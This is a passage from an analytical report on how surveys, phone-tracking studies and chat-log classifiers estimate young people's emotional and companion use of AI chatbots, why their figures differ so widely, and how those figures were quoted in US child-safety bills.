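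The pilot addresses the complaint that companies choose all the questions. It does less to address Reuel's complaint, because Anthropic still drew the sample, ran the model and decided what to share, and the outside teams never saw any conversations. None of the three teams set out to count emotional or companion use again. The Oxford team came closest by studying how people feel while using Claude, but Anthropic cautions that its published accuracy figures don't apply to judgements about users' emotional states.

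Reuel and her colleagues have built an alternative, the AI Observatory, from conversations that users agreed to share. It contains 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Unlike a company's logs, it covers several products and isn't controlled by any company. But people who agree to share their chats differ from people who don't, and the conversations date from 2023 to 2025. It also has only about five conversations per person, so it will miss most of what any one user does.

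*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) also analysed chat logs, in this case the ChatGPT conversations of study participants. In most exchanges, participants treated ChatGPT as an assistant or adviser. They treated it as a companion less often, though the share of these conversations grew gradually over the period, and many were about mental health. This fits the companies' finding that such use is a small part of the total, but OpenAI's merged category could hide a gradual rise like this one.

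OpenAI has published its instructions, so anyone could apply them to the AI Observatory's conversations, have people read a few thousand of the results, and estimate the sensitivity and specificity that the correction formula needs. This would test how well the instructions sort conversations, but outsiders would still need access to OpenAI's logs to check whether its sample is fair.

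## Phone records and the errors in self-report

The chatbot companies leave under-18s out of their published counts, so the best independent records of minors' use come from software on young people's own phones. Two organisations have published such records for large samples: Aura, an American company that sells monitoring software to parents, and Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator. In both sets, ChatGPT is common and any single companion app is rare.

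### Aura's records of American children

Aura's app shows parents what their children do on phones and tablets. Families can also turn on Aura's keyboard, which records what a child types and in which app. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) analysed these records from September 2024 to April 2025 for 6,488 children aged 4 to 17, adding network data to identify ChatGPT. Of these children, 32 percent had used an AI app. The share was 9 percent at ages 8 and 9, 42 percent at 13 and 14, and 50 percent at 15 to 17.

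Most of these children used AI apps very little. The median user spent about 11 seconds a day, or roughly 25 minutes over the average record of 141 days. A few heavy users raised the mean to 2.4 minutes a day, and one child averaged nearly three hours a day. Since the figures come mainly from typing, they probably leave out much of the time children spent reading replies.

Seven of the 17 most used apps were marketed for companionship. PolyBuzz led with 2.7 percent of all the children, followed by Character.AI with 2.0 percent. Replika, which Common Sense Media had named as an example in its 2025 survey, didn't reach the ten users needed to appear in the list. The seven apps had 423 users between them, counting a child once for each app, so the share of children who used at least one lies between 2.7 percent, if PolyBuzz's users included everyone else's, and

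423 / 6,488 = 0.065, or 6.5 percent,

if no child used two.

In Pew's survey, 9 percent of teens said they used Character.AI. Even if all 128 Character.AI users in Aura's records were between 13 and 17, they would make up only 3.8 percent of that age group in the records. Some teens may have answered Pew wrongly, but there are other good explanations for the gap. Aura's data exclude websites and voice chat, and they end several months before Pew's survey. Parents who pay for monitoring software may also be more likely to block companion apps, which the software lets them do.

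Maheux and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that their figures for teenagers are close to those of a 2024 Common Sense Media survey, in which 51 percent of 13- to 18-year-olds said they used AI chatbots. They also consider their estimates conservative, because the phone records missed so many ways of reaching a chatbot. But if the records missed a lot of use, the match can't show that both figures are right. Either the children in their study use AI more than most, or the survey's figure is too low as well.

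#### What the children typed

Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, went further and examined what children typed. Their sample was 3,363 children who had typed into at least one of 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. Everything a child typed into one app on one day counted as one record, called an app-day here. A language model then gave each of the 42,355 app-days every one of 11 labels that applied. The last column of the table shows the average number of app-days with each label among children who had at least one.

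| What the child typed | Share of app-days | Share of children | App-days per child who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI as a tool | 62% | 83% | 9.4 |
| Friend-like chat | 6% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Sought support for sadness, worry or loneliness | 3% | 12% | 3.1 |
| Sought support for anger or frustration | 1% | 8% | 2.3 |
| Romantic role-play | 8% | 15% | 7.1 |
| Sexual role-play | 15% | 16% | 11.8 |

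More children used chatbots for friend-like chat than for sexual role-play. But friend-like chat accounted for less than half as many app-days, because the children who did sexual role-play came back to it far more often. Either one could therefore be reported as children's main use of chatbots besides homework, depending on the measure.

Because the overlap between the two kinds of support is unknown, the share of these children who sought at least one could be anywhere from 12 to 21 percent. That range includes the 18 percent of chatbot users who told Pew they had got emotional support or advice. No other evidence in this field comes closer to confirming a survey figure, but the confirmation is weak. Pew asked whether people had ever done this, on any device, while Aura recorded only typing in apps, for nine months at most, and half the children used such apps on four days or fewer. The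 researchers also labeled a whole day on the basis of a single line, which could be quite ordinary. Their invented examples include "How are you doing today?" for friend-like chat and "My parents are so annoying" for seeking support for anger.

The model's accuracy at detecting support is also unclear. Maheux and colleagues tested it on 360 app-days that people had labelled, and it did well overall. But if those app-days resembled the full data, only about 11 of them involved support for sadness or worry, too few to measure the error rate for that label.

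#### From 6 percent to 42

Seven months before the paper came out, Aura (2025) announced that kids use AI for companionship "42% of the time". The announcement describes more than 3,000 children and more than 42,000 days of activity, so the data are almost certainly the same as the paper's. Yet in the paper, friend-like chat and both kinds of support add up to at most 11 percent of app-days.

Most of the 42 percent must therefore be something else, and the likeliest candidate is role-play. Aura's own summary says that 37 percent of the companionship interactions involved violence. That comes to

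0.42 × 0.37 = 0.155, or 15.5 percent of all use,

which is almost exactly the share of app-days with violent content in the paper. Aura's "companionship" thus seems to include nearly every violent story that a child acted out with a chatbot. Some of those children may well have thought of the character as company, but a boy who spends an evening fighting orcs with an AI-written elf hasn't obviously found a friend.

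News outlets changed the figure further. Futurism's *Kid Vicious* turned "42% of the time" into 42 percent of minors, and Axios' *AI companions* (2025) said that children "reported" using AI this way, although the figure came from their devices. Aura (2026) made a similar error, but one that understated the share of kids, when it announced the peer-reviewed paper. It said that 62 percent of kids used AI as a tool, but 62 percent was the share of app-days, and the share of kids was 83 percent.

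Earlier, in September 2025, Aura (2025) reported that children's messages to companion apps averaged 163 words. The later paper, which also covers companion apps, gives a mean of 8.7 words per message and a maximum of 124. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the two figures must measure different things, and 163 words may be the average for a whole session.

Aura has an interest in alarming figures because it charges parents $99 to $199 a year to watch over their children online. Five of the first paper's eight authors worked full-time for Aura, and three of those five reported equity in it. The other three authors came from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Both papers were peer-reviewed, and their claims are noticeably more restrained than those in the press releases. I trust the papers' counts much more than the company's headlines.

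### Ofcom's panel in Britain

For *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), Ofcom, which has no software to sell, hired a contractor to put tracking software on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14, each for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. Recruiters set quotas so that the sample would resemble the UK's children, and Ofcom weighted the results. Unlike Aura, Ofcom recorded visits to websites as well as apps, but not what the children typed.

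It found that 55 percent visited a standalone AI service within the 28 days. A third visited ChatGPT, including 48 percent of 13- and 14-year-olds. PolyBuzz and Character.AI each reached 2 percent, or about 14 children. Those few used them a good deal. Visitors to Character.AI spent almost three hours on it in the month, spread over 16 days. (Ofcom's text gives 6 minutes per day of use, but its table implies about 11. Six is the average over all 28 days.)

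Ofcom counts any visit longer than one second, even if it was accidental or ended at a login page. The quarter of visitors who used ChatGPT least averaged less than a minute on it over the whole month, so the share of children who did much with it is probably closer to a quarter than a third.

The tracking also has large gaps. Most children had only one device tracked, and the software doesn't work on Chromebooks, Amazon's Fire tablets or games consoles. It can't identify chatbots inside other services, such as Snapchat's My AI. Aura's researchers left out these embedded chatbots too, because AI chat isn't the main purpose of the apps that contain them. Missing them could matter a lot for estimates of emotional use, since 44 percent of the children in Ofcom's panel visited Snapchat, where My AI appears among a child's real friends.

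In an Ofcom survey reported in *Children’s Online Experiences* (2026), 56 percent of children aged 8 to 17 said they had used AI, and 11 percent of those users had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Those users are about 6 percent of all children in the age group. Ofcom's news page, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), gives the 11 percent as a share of all 8- to 17-year-olds, which is nearly double the 6 percent. The 6 percent is higher than the 2 percent on either companion app, as we would expect if many of these children talk to ChatGPT or My AI.

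### Why academic samples are small

University researchers have had trouble collecting such records themselves. Apple doesn't let outside research apps log which apps people use, so the pilot study in *Improving the Science of Adolescent Social Media and Mental Health* was limited to teenagers with Android phones. Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Screen Time*, put the iPhone's share among adolescents at about 80 percent. Aura's keyboard bypasses the restriction, which is why nearly 99 percent of the children in its study of typed text had Apple devices.

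Schmitt and colleagues got around it another way, with an app that runs whenever a participant opens or closes another app on a chosen list. Of the 400 Danish teenagers who enrolled in one of their studies, 312 set it up and 243 gave usable data. The study tracked social media, but a chatbot study would lose participants for the same reasons, and teenagers with something to hide would have an extra reason to give up on the installation.

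Donated conversations can show what young people talk about in much more detail. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), 11 people aged 13 to 21 donated 253 Character.AI conversations, some of which took 40 minutes to read. The researchers wanted examples to discuss with parents and experts. Data from 11 volunteers can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are.

### How survey answers go wrong

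#### Poor recall

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies…* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies of digital media use that had both logs and people's own estimates. The correlation between logs and estimates was 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a person who reports more use than another may easily have used less.

These studies mostly concern how much people use a device or service, while questions about emotional support concern whether a particular use ever happened. A girl who doesn't know how many hours she spent on ChatGPT last month can still remember telling it about her parents' divorce. She is less likely to remember complaining about a teacher for two minutes. Forgetting should therefore lower estimates of how many people have ever used a chatbot for emotional support, especially when the question is broad enough to include brief, ordinary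 exchanges.

When a question has a reference period, memory errors can also raise the estimate. A teen who confided in a chatbot six weeks ago but remembers it as three weeks ago will wrongly report it when asked about the past month.

Ofcom's two figures for AI use in general suggest some under-reporting in its survey. In the survey, 56 percent of 8- to 17-year-olds said they had ever used AI. In the device panel, 55 percent of 8- to 14-year-olds visited an AI service within four weeks. If children reported their use accurately, the panel's figure should be clearly lower, because it covers a much shorter time and leaves out the oldest children, who use AI most. Children may have forgotten some of their use or not realised that a service was AI. But the panel counts one-second visits, which inflates its figure, and Ofcom says that recruiting panellists online may have brought in more digitally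 engaged families.

#### Concealment

People report more behavior they consider embarrassing when they feel that their answers are private. Turner and colleagues (1998), in *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence*, randomly assigned American boys and young men aged 15 to 19 to answer either on paper or on a computer that played the questions through headphones. Reports of sex with other males and of injecting drugs were at least three times as common on the computer. Because assignment was random, the extra privacy must have caused the difference.

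Telling ChatGPT about a bad week carries far less stigma than injecting drugs, so the effect on reports of emotional use should be much smaller, though it may be larger for romance. An online questionnaire has no interviewer, but the parent who agreed to the survey may be nearby. Most parents told Pew they weren't okay with emotional use, and most of the young users in RAND's second survey had told no one about it.

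*What Parents Can See* analyses 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, from six forums for parents and two for teenagers. The two groups describe the behaviour differently, and the differences depend on what a parent can observe. People who post on Reddit aren't typical parents or teenagers, but a teenager who knows what his mother has noticed can easily adjust a survey answer to match.

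Aura's records allow a rough test for concealment of romance. Between 16 and 31 percent of the children who used AI apps typed romantic or sexual role-play, depending on how many did both. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, only 11 percent of companion users reported romantic or flirtatious interactions, which looks like clear evidence that teens hid something. But the bases differ, since 72 percent of teens in that survey counted as users, against 45 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds in Aura's first study. If those teenagers behaved like all the children whose typing Aura analysed, the share of everyone that age is

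0.45 × 0.16 = 0.07 to 0.45 × 0.31 = 0.14,

or 7 to 14 percent, and the survey's figure for all teens was 8. Concealment may have lowered the survey's figure, but this comparison can't show that it did.

#### Jokes

Teenagers sometimes lie in surveys because they find it funny. *An Exploratory Study about Inaccuracy and Invalidity in Adolescent Self-Report Surveys* (Fan et al., 2006) used data from a large American study that had questioned the same teenagers at school and later at home. Nearly all of those who had said at school that they had an artificial limb turned out not to have one.

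Respondents are more likely to joke when asked about being in love with a chatbot than when asked about homework help, so joke answers inflate the figures for romance and for a "best friend" more than those for ordinary support. They are probably more common in a classroom, where students can show each other their answers, than at home. Attention checks don't catch them because people who give joke answers have read the question.

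#### Careless and bogus answers

Some of the young adults who told Pew they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine were presumably rushing to collect the reward. Other respondents may say yes to a question because they think it will qualify them for a longer, better-paid survey.

Suppose that 2 percent of teens have a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and that 3 percent of a sample say yes to everything. The survey will find

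0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.049, or about 5 percent.

The estimate is two and a half times the true share, and about three in five of the people who reported romantic use clicked yes without thinking.

The damage spreads to other findings, because these respondents also say yes when the survey asks whether they feel lonely. Suppose that 20 percent of honest respondents are lonely, whether or not they have a chatbot romance. Among the apparent romantics the lonely share will be

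(0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02 × 0.20) / 0.049 = 0.69, or 69 percent.

A researcher would find that teens with chatbot romances are more than three times as likely to be lonely as everyone else, when there is actually no difference. Any survey that links a rare use of chatbots to loneliness, bullying or suicidal thoughts is open to this error, particularly if it relies on opt-in respondents and asks about both with yes-or-no questions.

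### Which way the errors push

| Error | Usual effect on the estimate | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Lowers it | Brief or ordinary conversations, questions about "ever" |
| Misdating | Raises it | Questions about the past week or month |
| Concealment | Lowers it | Romance, sexual role-play, a parent or interviewer nearby |
| Jokes | Raises it | Romance and close friendship, surveys in classrooms |
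| Careless or bogus answers | Raises it | Rare behaviours, opt-in panels |

These errors distort a survey figure as misses and false alarms distort a classifier's count. Call the share of actual users who answer no *m*, for missed, and the share of non-users who answer yes *f*, for false. If the true share is *p*, the survey finds

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true share of users, *p*, equals *f* / (*f* + *m*), where *f* is the share of non-users who falsely claim use and *m* is the share of users who forget or hide it. If *f* is 3 percent and *m* is 30 percent, they cancel out at 0.03 / 0.33, or about 9 percent. The survey will overstate any use rarer than that and understate any use more common. A true share of 4 percent will come out as nearly 6, and a true share of 20 percent as 16. The same survey of teenagers can therefore overstate chatbot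 romance, if it is rare, and understate emotional support, if it is common.

For most surveys, nobody knows what share of users say no (*m*) or what share of non-users say yes (*f*), so nobody knows whether the survey figure is too high or too low. A survey would report about 12 percent if the true share were 16 percent, 30 percent of users said no and 1 percent of non-users said yes. It would also report about 12 percent if the true share were 8 percent, 10 percent of users said no and 5 percent of non-users said yes. It is still possible to guess the direction of the error for some surveys. Pew's 12 percent for emotional support is more likely to be too low than too high, because Pew used a probability panel, which keeps out most bogus answers, and reached teens through their parents. The figures of 10 percent or less for romance, especially those from volunteers, are more likely to be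 too high.

### Why phone records can't settle the matter

Phone logs show when someone opened an app but not what they used it for, so not every difference between the logs and a survey is an error in the survey. Ofcom describes a 13-year-old girl who visited PolyBuzz 32 times on one Monday, for more than an hour and a half in total, and who used it on 24 of her 28 days in the study. She might have been confiding in a character about school, writing a long vampire story with it, or both, and Ofcom's records would look the same in each case.

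Aura's data show that children often use apps for something other than their intended purpose. In its September 2025 figures, homework help made up roughly one in eight conversations with companion apps. In the study of typed text, of the 852 children who chatted with any app as with a friend, more than 450 did so with ChatGPT, and of the 417 who sought support for sadness or worry, more than 250 sought it from ChatGPT. Counting only users of companion apps would miss many of these children and include others who only wanted help with homework.

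Even with the text, it's often impossible to tell whether a child raised a subject or followed the chatbot's lead, because Aura recorded only the child's side of the conversation. Maheux and colleagues also suggest that some children may cope with distress through role-play instead of asking for help. A girl whose character comforts a crying friend may be coping with her own distress, but the model would have labelled her messages as fiction.

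The records also don't always show who was typing. Parents' entries listed eight of the children in the study as one year old. Probably the parents mistyped a date of birth or someone else in the family was using the tablet. Ofcom removed 226 devices from its panel during fieldwork after checks that included looking for signs of adult use, such as banking apps.

Researchers' choices also change the totals, much as wording does in a survey. Schmitt and colleagues describe a study in which Google's app categories left YouTube out of social media, lowering the estimate of daily use by about half an hour. Aura's researchers didn't count Pengu, an app for raising virtual AI pets, as a companion app. Counting its 58 users would raise the upper limit for companion apps from 6.5 to 7.4 percent. They also had to decide how to treat days without data, since they couldn't tell whether a child had not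 used AI or had just switched to the ordinary keyboard.

That switch matters because children who know someone is recording them may behave differently, just as they may answer differently with a parent in the room. Ofcom warns of this effect, though it expects children to forget about the tracker over time. Maheux and colleagues suspect that children turned off Aura's keyboard before their most explicit conversations. Promises of anonymity may not reassure a cautious teenager either, and there is some reason for caution, since Schmitt and colleagues could match an unlabelled record of app use to the right person 15 to 22 percent of the time.

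Logs and surveys have different errors, so each can help check the other if both cover the same children. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of the research, calls for more automatic recording because so much of the evidence is self-reported. Aura is already running a study that combines both methods. Its published plan, *Technology Effects and Child Health*, describes regular surveys and device records for 1,000 or more children aged 8 to 17, and more than 500 had joined by December 2025. If Aura asked them whether they had confided in a chatbot and compared their answers with what they had typed, it could estimate both *m* and *f* for the first time, at least among children whose parents already monitor their phones.

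## Which features of a question move the figure

Almost any two of the surveys and log studies described so far differ in more than one way. The table compares the main studies.

| Study and date | Population | Words or definition | What counted as a yes | Period | Base and unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media: Robb and Mann, spring 2025 | US, 13 to 17 | "Interact with AI companions", ChatGPT included | Any frequency but "never" | Ever | All teens | 72% |
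| Same survey | US, 13 to 17 | Any of five social purposes | Ticked on a list | None given | All teens | 33% |
| Same survey | US, 13 to 17 | Emotional or mental health support | Ticked on a list | None given | All teens | 12% |
| RAND: McBain and colleagues, early 2025 | US, 12 to 21 | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | Yes, not no | Ever | Everyone surveyed | 13% |
| RAND: McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | US, 12 to 21 | The same, with "stressed" added | Yes, not no | Ever | Everyone surveyed | 19% |
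| Center for Democracy and Technology, summer 2025 | US high school students | Mental health support | Yes for the student or a friend | Past school year | All students | 42% |
| Pew: McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | US, 13 to 17 | "Emotional support or advice" | Yes, not no | Ever | All teens | 12% |
| Surgo Health, autumn 2025 | US, 13 to 24 | AI for mental health support | Said they had | None given | Disputed | 12% |
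| The Jed Foundation's school survey, 2025–26 | US students at 21 schools and districts | Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Any of the moods | None given | All students | Nearly 3 in 5 |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | US, 9 to 17 | "Discussing your feelings or personal problems" | Any frequency but "never" | Ever | All children | 32% |
| Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab, summer 2026 | 16 countries, 15 to 22 | Used AI as a companion | Said they had | Ever | Young people | 33% |
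| *Large Language Models in the UK*, December 2025 | UK adults | Companion platforms only | Any use | Ever | All adults surveyed | 20% |
| Elon University and the Washington Post, May 2026 | US adults online | Emotional or social use of general-purpose chatbots | Any of several purposes | None given | Adults online | 27% |
| Character.AI study, 2026 | US adult users | Companionship as main use | One answer only | Current | Users | 12% |
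| Same study | US adult users | A word such as "friend" or "partner" | Free description | Current | Users | 51% |
| Aura's typed text, 2025 | US children who used AI apps | Support for sadness, worry or loneliness | A model's label | Up to nine months | Children | 12% |
| Same records | US children who used AI apps | The same | A model's label | Up to nine months | App-days | 3% |
| Anthropic, April 2025 | Claude users | Emotional conversations | A model's label | 13 days | Conversations | 2.9% |
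| OpenAI, October 2025 | ChatGPT users | Signs of emotional attachment | A model's label | One week | Weekly users | 0.15% |

### Four surveys near 12 percent

Four 2025 surveys of young Americans used narrow questions about emotional support or mental health, and all four results were 12 or 13 percent. Broader questions to young people produced results from 32 to 72 percent. Some of these used a wide definition, some combined several items, and one used the looser phrase "discussing your feelings".

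Surgo Health's 12 percent can be compared with the other three figures only if it is a share of everyone surveyed, and published accounts disagree about whether it is. Shums Alikhan, who led the study, described it as a share of everyone surveyed in an interview with Hepburn, in *How Are Young People Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health?*. That account is now the most likely, since the smallest group the figure might describe already fitted badly with the survey's other results.

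The closeness of the four figures is still partly luck, because the surveys covered different ages. In RAND's first survey, 18- to 21-year-olds made up 37 percent of the weighted sample, and 22.2 percent of them said yes. The share among 12- to 17-year-olds was therefore

(0.131 − 0.37 × 0.222) / 0.63 = 0.078, or about 8 percent.

That is well below the 12 percent that Common Sense Media and Pew found among teenagers.

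RAND's second survey, at 19.2 percent, looks like the exception to the pattern, but age explains much of that too. The older group was 40.4 percent of the second sample, and 24.1 percent of them said yes, so the share among 12- to 17-year-olds was

(0.192 − 0.404 × 0.241) / 0.596 = 0.159, or about 16 percent.

Pew had found 12 percent among teenagers a month or so earlier. A gap of 4 points is about the largest that sampling error would usually produce between surveys of these sizes. Pew's results also rise with age. In February 2026, one in five American adults under 30 said they got emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

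RAND's figure for teenagers doubled between early 2025 and November. By then, McBain and colleagues had added "stressed" to the question. They had also drawn the first sample from both RAND's own panel and the Ipsos panel that Pew uses, but the second from RAND's alone.

A British survey fits the pattern less well. NTD's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity, surveyed nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales and found that 25 percent had used chatbots for mental health advice and support. The wording is as narrow as Pew's, but the result is twice as high. British teenagers may be more likely to use chatbots this way. The survey's topic may also have raised the figure, because it was about mental health and violence, and teenagers who have been thinking about a bad year may recall a conversation that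 they would forget in a survey about technology.

When the ages are matched and the British survey is included, narrow questions asked of teenagers give results from 8 to 25 percent. This range is much wider than four figures of 12 or 13 percent, but it still doesn't overlap with the results of the broad questions.

### What happens when random halves get different questions

Researchers in this field have done surprisingly little to test their questions. Common Sense Media, Pew, RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology could each have given two versions of the item on emotional or companion use to random halves of a sample, but none did. We can therefore only infer how much of the gap between any two of their surveys comes from wording. Experiments on other subjects give some idea of how much format alone can change an estimate.

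The most useful are Pew's. Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, describe an experiment with 4,581 American adults, who answered questions about 12 unpleasant events, such as losing a job or a home. A random half ticked whatever applied on a list, and the other half answered yes or no to each event. The yes-or-no half reported more of every event, by 8 points on average:

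- 19 percent said a health insurer had denied them coverage, against 13 percent of those ticking a list.
- 32 percent said they or a family member had had treatment for addiction, against 28 percent.
- 52 percent said a mechanic or home repairman had overcharged them, against 36 percent. This was the largest gap.

Lau and Kennedy think the higher figures are more accurate, because people rarely invent an addiction but may well skip one on a list. The same reasoning should apply to emotional support from a chatbot. It is weaker for chatbot romance, where jokes and careless answers could make up much of a small percentage, and a yes-or-no list gives a careless respondent more chances to say yes. Pew took one precaution when surveying teenagers by offering the answers "Yes, I have" and "No, I have not". Lau and Kennedy recommend spelling answers out like this because some people agree with whatever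 they are asked.

Robb and Mann asked teenagers to tick items on a list. In the three examples above, the yes-or-no format produced figures 1.14 to 1.46 times as high as the list format did. If the same held for emotional support, Robb and Mann's 12 percent would have been 14 to 18 percent in Pew's yes-or-no format, and the two surveys would no longer match.

The correction could be larger or zero. In an earlier Pew experiment, 78 percent of people said yes when asked whether "honor and duty are my core values" described them well, but only 44 percent selected it from a list. Lau and Kennedy note that vague questions about attitudes seem more sensitive to format than questions about events. Robb and Mann's item asked how teens "use or view" AI companions, which is partly a question about attitudes.

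Layout also affects the figure. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* reports no difference between the two formats when both appear as grids, and a higher count from yes-or-no questions only when each stands alone. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* found the same pattern in earlier research, with differences under 2 points for grids and about 3 to 24 points for separate questions. If Pew's teenagers saw all eight chatbot uses in one grid, the format may have added almost nothing to the figures.

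#### Format changes the level more than the ranking

The events ranked in nearly the same order of frequency in both halves of Lau and Kennedy's experiment. Rankings therefore offer a way to tell a difference in format from a difference in meaning. If two surveys differ only in format, the uses of chatbots should rank in roughly the same order in both, even if all the percentages are higher in one.

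Emotional support was the least common of the eight uses in Pew's survey, and discussing feelings was the least common of the seven in Common Sense Media's AI census, although the census figure was three times as high. In the Jed Foundation's survey, however, using AI when sad, stressed or lonely was about as common as using it for academics.

#### Where an item stands on a list

The order of options matters mostly when people tick a list. In Pew's experiment with personal traits, people ticked whichever trait came first about 14 points more often than whichever came last, while the yes-or-no format showed no such effect. Across 21 other Pew surveys, the first option had an average advantage of 3 points in lists and none in yes-or-no questions.

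That concerns items within one question. Whole questions can also influence each other, as the British survey may illustrate, but Lau and Kennedy did not test for this.

#### Frequency scales and examples

The two highest figures from Common Sense Media, 72 percent for companions and 37 percent of AI users for feelings, both come from frequency scales. Lau and Kennedy's experiments had no such scale, so the 8-point difference they found can't be applied here. The best available limit on the scale's effect comes from the census. If everyone who chose "less than once a month" would have said no to a plain yes-or-no question, and all the more frequent users would have said yes, the scale multiplied the figure for feelings by 37/23, or about 1.6.

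The effect of naming example chatbots is even less certain. Robb and Mann named ChatGPT in their definition, and RAND added Character.AI and Meta AI as examples in its second survey. More examples should remind more people of something they have done, but neither survey shows how large this effect is.

### Two definitions applied to the same conversations

Definitions are easier to test on chat logs because a researcher can apply two of them to the same text. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, using 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection.

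A language model scored each conversation on how central mental health was, how far the user was seeking help, how clinical the language was and how severe the distress was. The researchers then counted conversations under two definitions. The narrow one required a real, identifiable person who was explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 1,317 conversations (0.21 percent) met it. The broad one included any conversation where mental health came up, even in passing, such as a short story about a depressed detective, and 30,394 (4.90 percent) met it. The broad count was 23 times the narrow one, although the people, dates and product were the same.

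The true difference may be smaller. When human reviewers checked 370 conversations, the classifier's specificity was 95 percent. At that rate, false alarms alone would come to about 5 percent of all conversations, as many as the entire broad count. But 370 conversations are too few to fix the specificity precisely, and it could easily be 97 percent. With the reported sensitivity of 87 percent, the correction formula for classifiers then gives

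(0.049 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.023, or 2.3 percent.

That is 11 times the narrow count instead of 23, and the narrow count must contain some false alarms too.

OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01 percent of messages, while Common Sense Media found that 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions. McBain and colleagues suggest that the two figures reflect different definitions. Definitions surely matter, but the second figure is 7,200 times the first, a far larger gap than their own experiment can account for. OpenAI's figure is also a share of messages rather than of people.

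### Ranking the features

The table below ranks features by ratio because percentage points are a poor way to compare a change from 0.21 to 4.90 percent with one from 36 to 52 percent. It uses the largest clear contrast for each feature.

| Feature | Contrast | Ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Any mention of mental health or explicit help-seeking: 4.90% and 0.21% | 23 | Same conversations |
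| Frequency | Ever or daily use of companion platforms in Britain: 20.2% and 1.5% | 13 | Same adults |
| Unit | Children or app-days, support for sadness: 12% and 3% | 4 | Same records |
| Number of answers allowed | Companionship in a free description or as the one main use: 51% and 12% | 4 | Same users |
| Combining items | Any of five social purposes or emotional support alone: 33% and 12% | 3 | Same teens |
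| Including friends | "You or a friend" or own use: 42% and roughly 17 to 24% | About 2 | Inferred |
| Frequency scale | Any answer but "never" or at least monthly: 37% and 23% | Up to 1.6 | Inferred |
| Base | Chatbot users or all teens: 18% and 12% | 1.5 | Same teens |
| Yes-or-no format | Yes or no or ticking a list: 52% and 36% | 1.4 | Random halves |
| Place on a list | First or last: 57% and 42% | 1.4 | Varied order |

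Which features matter most depends on the examples compared. Among the teenagers Robb and Mann surveyed, the figure varied 8-fold with the definition of use, from 72 percent who had interacted with a companion to 9 percent who saw one as a friend. Frequency had a larger effect in Britain.

The large ratios mostly compare different behaviours. A girl who tried a Character.AI wizard once counts towards the 72 percent but not the 9 percent, and both classifications are correct. Combining items also changes which behaviour is measured. In Robb and Mann's survey, 33 percent of teens chose at least one of five social purposes, but no single purpose was chosen by more than 18 percent. The percentages for the five purposes add up to 59, so those teens chose nearly two each on average.

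In the experiments with yes-or-no lists and list positions, the behaviour stays the same and only the answers change, so at least one of the two versions must be in error. These effects are the smallest in the table. The estimates therefore range from a few percent to nearly three quarters mainly because researchers count different things, and much less because people say yes more often in some formats than in others.

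Question wording explains some gaps more fully than others. The gap between 72 and 12 percent is the clearest case because Robb and Mann got both figures from the same teenagers in the same survey, so Pew's sample and timing aren't needed to explain it.

The gap between Pew's 12 percent and the 38 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds in the AI census is harder to explain, because no sample received both questions. Dividing the census figure by 1.6 to adjust for the frequency scale gives about 24 percent, which closes roughly half of the 26-point gap. The scale is unlikely to account for more than that. The rest could come from the phrase "discussing your feelings", the wider range of AI products or real growth.

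A change in wording could account for all of the 6-point rise in RAND's figure, from 13 to 19 percent. When Pew asked about the same events in a different format, the results differed by an average of 8 points. When two surveys differ in format or wording, a gap of less than about 10 points is weak evidence that their respondents behave differently.

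## Measurement that would serve safety policy

American politicians began quoting these percentages soon after publication. On October 28, 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and said that "More than seventy percent of American children are now using these AI products." Senator Chris Murphy, a cosponsor, said that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were "turning to chatbots as a substitute for friendship". Both quotes are from a press release by Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots* (2025), which gives no source for either number. The most likely source is Common Sense Media's finding, published that July, that 72 percent of teens had used AI companions.

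Hawley's claim is roughly right if "these AI products" means chatbots of any kind, since 64 percent of teens told Pew they used chatbots. But the bill bans AI companions, which fewer children use. Murphy's claim is wrong. In Common Sense Media's survey, 9 percent of teens used or viewed AI companions as a friend, and 4 percent spent more time with them than with their friends.

### Where the bills and inquiries stand

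The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). It was still awaiting a full Senate vote in late June, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes the bill. In August a Senate committee advanced four child safety bills, some covering chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash with a House-passed package that several senators had called "toothless".

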